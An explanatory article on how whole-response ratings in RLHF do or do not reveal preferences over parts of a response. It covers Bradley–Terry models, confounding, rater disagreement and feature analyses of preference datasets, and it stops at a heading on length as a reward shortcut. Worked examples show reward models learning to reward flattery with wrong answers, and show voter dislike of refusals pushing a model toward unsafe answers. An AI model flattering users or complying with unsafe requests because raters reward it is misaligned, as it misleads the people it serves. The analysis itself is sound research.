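# What ratings of whole AI responses reveal and hide about preferences over their parts

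## What a rating of a whole response records

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems produce. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have used it to shape qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or a sensible length. Usually, a person reads a response and gives it a thumbs-up or a score, or reads two responses and picks the better one. A holistic rating is a single judgement of this kind about a whole response.

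A response has many components, meaning anything within it that a rater might value separately. In an answer to a medical question, these include the facts, the tone, the length, and perhaps a reassuring opening line and a chain of reasoning. A rater's component preference is how much their judgement would change if one component changed and the rest stayed the same. Holistic ratings do not record component preferences, but training on them can strengthen any component of an approved response, including ones the rater disliked or never noticed.

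### From ratings to a trained assistant

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can only continue text, and train it on example answers until it follows instructions. Next they collect people's judgements of its responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a single number, how much raters will like a response. In the last step, the assistant writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from becoming too different from how it was at the start of this step.

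The standard early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write model answers and to rank the system's outputs. The example answers covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000. The final step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs in place of the contractors. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the system had learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than any broader "human values".

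In this procedure, the assistant learns only from a model's guess at what the raters would have said, and that guess is a single number for the entire response. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the final token receives the whole score and every earlier token receives zero. This signal doesn't distinguish the sentence that pleased the rater from the one that did not.

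Training recipes have become more complex since 2022. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes pipelines with many rounds that combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. AI judges now supply some of the comparisons that people used to make, and some methods drop the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. But developers who train on preferences still mostly use judgments of complete responses.

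### The Bradley–Terry model

A choice between two responses is not a number, so developers need a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which is closely related to the rating system used in chess. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

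P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 between the scores gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The higher-scoring response can still lose, which allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes.

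The same relation is often easier to handle in log-odds. The odds of A winning are the probability that it wins divided by the probability that it loses, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gap equals the log-odds of winning, so each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A one-point lead, for example, gives A a 73% chance of winning, or odds of about 2.7 to 1.

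To train a reward model on this basis, developers use it to score both responses in each pair and compute a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, a standard statistical technique applied to unusually complicated inputs.

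The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, would not change any predicted choice. A score of 4 therefore means nothing on its own. It also cannot show that a response to one prompt was better than a response to another, because no rater compared the two.

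The model makes strong assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists and describes as often violated in practice. Preferences must be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A single score per response must be enough to determine preferences, which may depend only on the difference between scores and not on which annotator is judging. Suppose raters prefer a brief answer to a thorough one, a thorough answer to a witty one, and a witty answer to a brief one, each time by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then settles on the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, that approximation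 gives the three answers equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair, which hides the raters' clear preferences.

### How little one comparison carries

A label that names the winner of a pair has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If one response already had a 90% chance of winning, the label adds about 0.47 bits on average. A complete ranking of four responses can carry more, up to 4.6 bits, because four responses can be ordered in 24 ways.

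Developers accept this limited signal for a practical reason. *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) notes in its discussion of paired comparisons that people generally find it easier to compare two things than to give each a numerical score, and that they do so more accurately. But comparisons record less detail. Most obviously, a pairwise choice may hide how intense the preference was, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) remarks. A rater who prefers an answer because it is slightly smoother records the same choice as a rater who prefers it because the other answer is dangerous. Even when an interface asks for intensity, developers may not use the answer. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters placed each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and the developers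 then reduced the result to a binary label to train the reward model.

Keeping all eight points would help show how strongly a rater prefers one response, but it would not help much to show which parts the rater prefers, because even a strong preference for response A is a preference for the whole response. Wu and colleagues observe that people find it hard to compare outputs reliably when each contains a different mixture of faults. A rater comparing an answer that has a factual slip with one that rambles has to weigh one fault against the other. The label doesn't record how the rater weighed them, which is what an analyst of component preferences would like to see.

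The label is also relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. If both answers are wrong, the label records only which wrong answer someone preferred.

### Aspects and segments

The components of a response can be aspects or segments. An aspect is a property of the whole response, such as correctness, tone or length. A segment is a part of the text, such as a span of words, a sentence or a reasoning step. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction between the category of an error (such as whether the text is false or irrelevant) and the density of the feedback (such as whether it is given once per response or once per sentence). An aspect can depend on one segment or on many. A single false sentence makes the whole response less accurate, whereas a condescending tone may come from all the lines together rather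 than from any one of them.

A small example makes this concrete. A user has written a business plan and asks an assistant whether the break-even sum in it is right, that is, the calculation of how many units the business must sell before its income covers its costs. The plan gives fixed costs of $60,000 a year, a price of $25 per unit and a production cost of $10 per unit. The user has divided $60,000 by the price and arrived at 2,400 units. But each sale leaves only $15 to set against the fixed costs, so the true figure is 4,000. The assistant's reply may be correct or wrong, and it may be flattering or plain, which gives four possible replies:

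| | Plain | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The figure should be 4,000 units, because each sale contributes $15. | This is a superb plan. The figure should be 4,000 units, because each sale contributes $15. |
| **Wrong** | The figure should be 6,000 units, because each sale contributes $10. | This is a superb plan. The figure should be 6,000 units, because each sale contributes $10. |

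All four replies reject the user's own figure, so the wrong ones can't benefit from agreeing with the user, and the praise is the only flattery. Correctness and flattery are aspects here, but each can also be located in the text. Any flattery is in the first sentence, and any mistake is in the second.

Feedback on such a reply can take four formats. In whole-response feedback, the rater gives the reply a single score or a thumbs up or down, or chooses between it and another reply. In aspect feedback, the rater scores accuracy and tone separately, although the rater's overall impression can influence both scores (the halo effect). In span feedback, the rater marks particular words, such as the "$10", and says what is wrong with them. In step feedback, the rater labels each step of the reasoning, so the choice of $10 as the contribution per sale and the division that follows are labelled separately.

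### Three different questions

Discussions of preference data often conflate three questions with different answers: what the rater cares about, what predicts the rater's choices, and what a model trained on those choices learns.

Knowing what a rater cares about means knowing how they would have made choices they mostly never faced, such as whether they would have chosen the same correct reply without the praise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar frame this as a causal problem. The rater assigns each response a value that nobody observes, and the dataset records only the resulting choice. Inferring what caused the choices requires further conditions, which ordinary data collection may not meet.

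Which features predict raters' choices depends on the dataset. If the correct replies in a dataset also tend to be long, length will predict which reply wins, even among raters who are indifferent to length or mildly dislike it. Length may predict the choice accurately for every pair in that dataset and still fail when raters see a long reply that is wrong.

What a trained model learns depends on both the dataset and the model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes one way a model can learn something different from what the dataset records.

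*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that if a large share of the preferred responses are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry reward model may give more weight to detail and politeness for all prompts, including those where neither affected the choice.

Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, and which one they choose also affects the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and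 Llama, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through and did not close. Larger datasets reduced it, and with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more the difference between Gemma and Llama largely faded, but a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

The test is narrow. It relies mainly on one-word answers, and the reward models trained for the experiment were small, with two to three billion parameters. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot replies presumably offer little guidance on whether love is greater than freedom, so the base model may have had an unusually large influence on the scores for this question. Still, training on the same raters' choices produced different scores in the two cases, so a reward model's high score for some component is, by itself, weak evidence that the raters liked it.

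## When preferences over parts can be recovered from whole ratings

An analyst can sometimes work out a rater's preferences over components exactly from judgements of whole responses alone. This depends mainly on which responses the rater compared. Even thousands of comparisons may carry no information about a component, but a few hundred well-chosen ones can be enough to estimate its effect.

### Weights and differences

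The simplest assumption is that a rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of its components:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + c

Here z₁ is the amount of component 1 in the response, w₁ is the weight the rater gives it, and so on. The last term, c, covers anything that depends only on the prompt, such as the rater's enjoyment of questions about gardening. If this formula is correct, each weight is a component preference.

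Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of response A beating response B equal the gap between their scores:

log-odds = w₁ × (z₁ in A − z₁ in B) + w₂ × (z₂ in A − z₂ in B) + …

The prompt's contribution c is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The weights remain only as multipliers of the differences between the two responses. Each kind of pair gives the analyst one equation, and finding ten weights needs ten equations, none of which can be derived from the others.

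### What no number of comparisons can reveal

If a component never differs within a pair, its weight is always multiplied by zero, so any weight fits the data equally well. For example, if a developer's model is equally polite in every response, raters' choices between those responses don't reveal how much they care about politeness, even if they care a great deal.

Two components that always vary together are confounded, and the analyst can find only their joint effect. Among the previous section's four replies about the business plan, the two flattering ones open with "This is a superb plan", which also makes them five words longer than the plain ones. Someone comparing only those four replies cannot tell whether a rater prefers praise or slightly longer answers. Separating the two preferences would require another reply with a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Thanks for sharing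 your plan."

Amounts that depend on the prompt alone cancel, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that leaving the prompt out of the analysis is still rarely safe, because the prompt often changes how much a component of the response is worth. In their example, a summary should ideally be more concise than a piece of creative writing. An analyst who pools the two tasks will estimate a preference for conciseness that fits neither.

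The overall size of the weights is uncertain too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a model in which each response has an average score and a spread around it, and shows that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. This ambiguity is not visible in a Bradley–Terry model because the amount of noise is fixed in advance. A weight of 2 on correctness could belong to a rater who cares strongly and chooses carelessly, or to one who cares half as much and chooses more carefully. If the noise is the same for all responses, the ratio between two weights is still meaningful. The paper adds information about how likely each response is to meet each of two fixed quality standards, which lets an analyst identify both the average and the spread.

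### Four replies and two raters

Suppose that, in judging the business-plan replies, rater 1 gives a weight of 2 to correctness and 0.5 to flattery, while rater 2 does the reverse. If both compare the correct, flattering reply with the wrong, plain one, the score gap is still 2.5 for each rater, and both choose the correct, flattering reply 92.4% of the time.

Repeating this comparison a million times would establish only that the two weights add up to 2.5. Weights of 3 and −0.5 also add up to 2.5, and they describe a rater who dislikes flattery, so the analyst cannot tell whether the rater wants it.

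A pair that sets correctness against flattery lets the analyst separate the two weights. Suppose one reply is correct and plain and the other is wrong and flattering. Rater 1 has a score gap of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and picks the correct reply 81.8% of the time, while rater 2 has a gap of −1.5 and picks it 18.2% of the time. The analyst now knows that rater 1's weights sum to 2.5 and differ by 1.5, so the weight on correctness is (2.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 2 and the weight on flattery is 0.5.

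Real data contain choices rather than exact probabilities, so the estimated weights have errors that depend on the mix of pairs. If rater 1 judges each of these two pairs 100 times, the standard error of either weight is about 0.23, small enough to conclude that rater 1 probably likes flattery a little. If instead 190 of the 200 comparisons use the pair in which correctness and flattery go together, and only ten use the pair that sets them against each other, the standard error rises to about 0.43, and the flattery weight of 0.5 can no longer be distinguished from zero.

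In a worse case, a single comparison can determine whether a harmful feature is rewarded. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs an example with the same layout as the four replies, with two features that are each present or absent. One feature is harmful, with a true weight of −1, and the other is mildly good, with a weight of 0.1. All the comparisons but one vary only the good feature. In the one that varies the harmful feature, the rater has about a 27% chance of choosing the worse option by accident. If that happens, the fitted weight on the harmful feature can come out positive, and a system that maximises the fitted reward then picks an option that contains it. Adding more comparisons that vary only the good feature does not reduce this risk. A more cautious method, which lowers the estimated reward of options where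 there is little data, avoids the error as the dataset grows.

Pairs that set one component against another are also hard to judge. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that developers commonly discard a pair if the rater cannot decide. The researchers would rather let the rater label it "incomparable", since the label shows where two objectives conflict. But they prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats such labels sensibly has a convex training loss, which would guarantee that training could not get stuck in a false minimum.

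### When one part changes the value of another

So far, each component has added the same amount to the score whatever else the response contains. Rater 3, however, enjoys flattery only if the answer is correct. For this rater, a correct answer is worth 1.5, and flattery in a correct answer is worth a further 1. The formula for the score therefore needs an extra term for the combination of correctness and flattery, which statisticians call an interaction.

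| Chance of choosing the reply named first | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering, against wrong and plain | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Correct and plain, against wrong and flattering | 81.8% | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| Correct and flattering, against correct and plain | 62.2% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| Wrong and flattering, against wrong and plain | 62.2% | 88.1% | 50.0% |

Rater 3 behaves exactly like rater 1 on the two pairs that distinguished rater 1 from rater 2. An analyst who assumed a simple weighted sum would therefore conclude that rater 3 gives flattery a weight of 0.5 in every reply. A system trained on that estimate would be rewarded for flattering people while misinforming them, which rater 3 does not value.

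There are now three unknowns (correctness, flattery and their interaction), so the analyst needs a third pair. Either of the last two rows in the table would work. The two original pairs share no reply, so the analyst can't tell how the replies in one pair compare with those in the other until a third comparison connects the pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general rule that scores are comparable only between items, or features, linked by similar comparisons in the training data.

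The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of components. Ten yes-or-no components have ten weights, but 45 possible two-way interactions and 1,024 combinations. Nobody collects enough judgements to estimate all of these, so in practice analysts assume that most interactions are zero.

When components interact, how much a rater likes flattery depends on what else is in the response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt a summary from political science and statistics, the average marginal component effect. It is the chance that a response with the component beats an otherwise equivalent response without it, averaged over some mix of the other components. The analyst chooses the mix, and that choice can change the result. If half the replies are correct, flattery wins 61.6% of the time with rater 3 and 62.2% with rater 1. If nine in ten are correct, it wins 70.8% of the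 time with rater 3 and still 62.2% with rater 1.

### Four conditions, and whether ordinary data meet them

The worked example assumes that the choices come from the rater's preferences and that the analyst knows which components matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which preference data would support causal conclusions, including predictions about responses that no rater has seen. They borrow most of these conditions from research on medical and social interventions, and regard each prompt and its two responses as a treatment given to a rater.

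**Consistency** means that the recorded label is the choice this rater would make when shown this pair. Ordinary data usually meet this condition, apart from recording mistakes. But a consistent label may not express the rater's considered preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a choice as attention multiplied by the score gap, plus a default tendency to pick one of the responses. It proves that for any scores and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices perfectly. In the business-plan example, rater 2's 18.2% could come from someone who never checks the arithmetic and usually clicks on the friendlier reply. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not distinguish that person from someone who actually prefers flattery.

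**Unconfoundedness** means that the pairs a rater sees are unrelated to how that rater would judge them. Randomly assigning prompts to raters would achieve this, but many developers collect ratings from users who wrote the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about obscure conditions, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. Other users ask simpler questions and might hate the jargon. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that jargon pleases people because they ask about obscure conditions, when it pleases them because they are experts. An analyst who knows which users are experts can solve the problem by estimating each group's preferences separately, provided each group has seen enough different combinations.

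**Overlap** means that every combination of components has some chance of appearing. Exact wording can't realistically meet this condition, since nearly every pair of texts is unique and often has only one rater. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap only for the underlying features. Ordinary data often barely meet even this weaker condition. For example, questions about work tend to receive formal answers, so formal replies to casual questions are scarce, and complete answers are rarely short.

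**Sufficiency of the latent features** means that some set of features captures everything in the prompt and response that affects the reward. Such a set may well exist, but the analyst has to find it. If the analyst leaves out a feature that raters like, correlated features will receive some of its credit. The same problem arises with reward models, which have to learn the features from the text without labels for them. This condition is the hardest to defend because no analysis of the ratings alone can confirm that the set is complete.

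The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker conditions may be enough if the data come from several settings, since a correlation that holds in one setting may be absent in another.

### Two experiments with known preferences

To test how much weak overlap matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a rater with known weights. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each response has scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and set the reward to one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score. They then used a formula to label the better response in each pair. The reward model was given only the texts and the labels, so it had to learn which features mattered.

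They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs. In each set, they controlled the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in following instructions. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. If the scores follow a normal distribution, conflicting pairs make up a share of the training set equal to 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.

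| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs in training (by the formula) | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changes, so a developer who tested the model only on data like its training set would notice little difference. Accuracy on conflicting pairs drops by almost seven points, towards the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between the two scores across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get without trying to correlate them.

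Conflicting pairs are harder to judge in any case, which accounts for the gap of about five points in the first row. The correlations were never perfect, so the weights would still be recoverable with unlimited data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present the decline as a statistical problem caused by too few informative pairs.

Their other experiment studies raters with different aims. In one half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, mostly to ordinary requests. In the other half, they chose the less harmful response, mostly to prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The rater's aim and the type of prompt therefore coincide completely. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had expanded the dataset with synthetic labels for the missing cases, such as which response to a provocative prompt is more helpful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this version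 to vary how often aim and prompt type matched, and trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 examples at each setting.

All three models received the rater's aim as an input. The basic model processed it together with the text. The two-headed model built one shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model added a training penalty for being able to predict the rater's aim from the shared representation. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, in which raters with one aim judge the other type of prompt.

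| Share of training examples in which aim and prompt type match | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When aim and prompt type always matched in training, every model did poorly on mismatched cases, although they scored between 64% and 68% on matched ones. The adversarial design did slightly worse than the other two here, though it was the best of the three at the other settings. It gained more than five points when just a tenth of the training examples were mismatched. The better architecture therefore helped only when training included some mismatched examples. The problem would be harder for developers, because they rarely know what each rater was trying to judge.

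### Raters who differ

Reward models usually learn from many raters' choices, without information about who made which choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that influences a judgement but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they were following.

When equal numbers of choices from rater 1 and rater 2 are pooled, the correct, flattering reply beats the wrong, plain one 92.4% of the time, and the correct, plain reply beats the wrong, flattering one exactly half the time. The analyst would conclude that correctness and flattery each have a weight of 1.25, although neither rater has those weights.

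Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the alternatives, standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The score doesn't depend on how much each person gains or loses. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading the information and the other 20% gain 10, the average benefit is 1.2 per user. But responses that include the information lose four comparisons in five, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

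Pooling does less damage if raters' disagreement is like random noise, independent and identically distributed across responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild further assumptions, training then ranks responses by their average value to raters. Outside such cases, no method can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices also cannot show whether people who value one option highly tend to value another highly, and argues for asking raters to pick the best of three.

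Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. When they trained on the helpfulness half of the HH-RLHF data, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two halves combined. The drop is a sign of hidden context but doesn't identify it. Developers can still use the predicted range without knowing what the context is. When Siththaranjan and colleagues judged responses by the low end of the range, one version of their model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 13% of prompts designed to defeat safety training, down from 32%, with no change in its accuracy in judging helpfulness.

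Another approach is to estimate weights for each rater separately, but that takes more data per person than developers usually have. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people in the public PRISM dataset, who had rated several models' answers to their own prompts. Their statistical model indicated stable differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length. But the typical participant had only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.021. The correlations were similarly low in simulations, even when the simulated people really did differ by the estimated amount. Personal weights did not improve predictions of which responses people would rank higher.

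### Varying the parts by design

Market researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because products are also bundles of attributes. Their method, conjoint analysis, grew out of a 1964 paper by the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey, which showed that, under certain conditions, people's rankings of combinations are enough to measure each attribute's separate contribution. One condition is that the attributes don't interact, so someone who prefers flattery in correct replies must also prefer it in wrong ones. Rater 3 doesn't meet this condition.

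According to Quirk's *A short history of conjoint analysis*, the theory moved into marketing just before 1970, when Paul Green saw that it might explain how buyers make complicated decisions. Green and Vithala Rao published their method in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) counted hundreds of applications in business, government and non-profit institutions.

*Your Reviews Replicate You* (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes a current version of this method. Researchers divide a product into attributes, such as a computer monitor's panel type and resolution, and give each attribute several levels. They then choose a limited set of combinations in which the attributes vary independently. Respondents pick one product from each of several pairs, and logistic regression on their choices estimates a value for each level. The arithmetic is the same as for the weighted sum of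 components, but here the researchers create the overlap themselves. The usual drawback is that people tire when they face many complicated profiles and begin to rely on shortcuts. Xuan and colleagues replace the human respondents with language models that draw on individual Reddit users' past reviews, and report that the models predicted those users' actual preferences with 88% accuracy.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend a similar change for AI preference data. Developers would generate pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, balance them across different groups of raters, and ask some raters to explain their choices. This requires fine control over what the model writes. A manufacturer can change a monitor's panel without changing its resolution, but when a developer rewrites a reply to be warmer, it often becomes longer or less direct too.

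## What analysts have read out of existing preference data

Developers already train on large collections of comparisons that nobody balanced in this way. Analysts can search these collections for features that raters tend to favor and try to remove the influence of features such as length. They can also test what a reward model has learned from such data.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

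*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between measurable and expressed preferences in a dataset. A preference about a feature is measurable if the compared responses differ in that feature, because raters' choices could then reveal it. The preference is expressed if the feature predicts which response raters chose.

Neither a measurable preference nor an expressed one is the same as a component preference, which is causal. If every pair set the correct, flattering reply about the business plan against the wrong, plain one, a preference for flattery would be both measurable and expressed, yet the raters might be choosing the reply for its correctness and still dislike the flattery.

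Analysts can study which preferences a dataset can measure before anyone labels its responses. Movva and colleagues compare PRISM with a newer dataset, Community Alignment. Annotators for both were told to hold conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, prompted to write four at a time that expressed diverse values. They differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer practical steps. The two datasets can therefore answer different questions about raters.

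### From pairs of texts to named features

Earlier analysts usually chose a few features in advance, such as politeness, and tested whether raters preferred them. Movva and colleagues instead used a three-step method to find the features in the data.

They use an embedding model to convert each response into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, then subtract one response's numbers from the other's. The result describes how the two responses differ, but a person can't read it, so they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs this difference from a few features. The network has 32 features for each dataset and uses about four per pair, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable contrast. A feature is positive if response A has more of it, negative if response B has more, and zero if it doesn't distinguish them.

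Next, to name each feature, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which the feature has a large value and ask what separates the responses. They repeat this to get five candidate descriptions. A second language model then reads each description and judges which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. If its judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain.

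The last step is a regression for each surviving feature:

log-odds of A winning = α + β × (feature value) + γ × (difference in word count)

The coefficient β describes how the feature relates to winning when the difference in length stays the same. To make β easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the change in win rate between pairs where a response has less of the feature than its rival and pairs where it has more.

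### What the datasets contain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets. One comes from LMArena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Another uses upvotes on Reddit comments. The table gives some of the effects they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold text) | +19 points |
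| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

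A change of −31 points means that when two LMArena responses are equally long and only one refuses, the refusal wins roughly 35% of the time and the other response wins 65%.

The researchers compared such features with an ordinary reward model trained on the same choices to see how much of raters' behaviour the features capture. Their measure, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On the five datasets they analyse most closely, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Averaged across those datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but the share was 93% on LMArena and only 30% on HH-RLHF. Part of that gap may arise because the method uses only the responses, not the prompt, and HH-RLHF's raters had different aims for different types of prompt.

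Some evidence also suggests that the features resemble raters' own reasons. In part of Community Alignment, annotators explained in writing why they chose a response, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of them matched at least one feature active in that pair of responses, while 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly picked inactive features.

The same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while dislike of it was the largest effect in PRISM. Developers often train a model on several datasets, so raters in one dataset may be rewarding what raters in another penalise.

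Results also depend on whether the judge is a human or an AI model, and AI models now supply many of the labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges strongly penalised responses with more citations or with mismatched ones, and that AI judges did not. The AI judges did notice some defects in references. Their support for a response fell by 6 to 20 percentage points when the researchers gave the cited publications false years or scrambled their titles.

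### Acting on an expressed preference

Emphasising sustainability had one of the largest negative effects in the table, but Community Alignment's annotators probably did not object to sustainability itself. Three-quarters of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that the topic was irrelevant to what users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in response to a prompt about home insulation, where it is relevant.

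LMArena voters' dislike of refusals had more serious consequences. The refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers often contained unsafe content. The researchers trained a reward model on these votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. It chose the right response 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other skills such as mathematics and following instructions.

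The voters presumably wanted those answers, so relabelling overrode their preference rather than uncovering a truer one. The experiment still shows that the feature affected training. An analyst can predict what a model will learn from the votes using expressed preferences alone, without knowing why voters rejected refusals.

This kind of analysis is less useful for understanding the raters. Movva and colleagues state that they can't be sure their features cause people's choices. The regressions control only for length, so a feature's estimated effect can include the effects of other features that accompany it. The researchers checked further in a few cases. For example, LMArena's voters tended to reject answers that avoided sexual content, and that effect persisted when the regression also controlled for refusals.

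### The missing component: correctness

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness might have dominated raters' choices and embeddings probably don't represent it well. Their list of features is therefore weak evidence of how much raters value correctness.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) models users' choices using each response's length, formatting and accuracy, which is scored from 0 to 10. Accuracy has the largest effect, but most of that effect comes from differences at the low end of the scale. With other features equal, a typical user who picks one of the two responses chooses one scored 7 over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but a perfect response over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. A response longer by one standard deviation is chosen 60% of the time.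 Among answers that are already mostly accurate, extra length can therefore influence choices slightly more than the remaining improvement in accuracy. These figures describe how users chose, and users can miss errors.

### Length as a shortcut to a high reward

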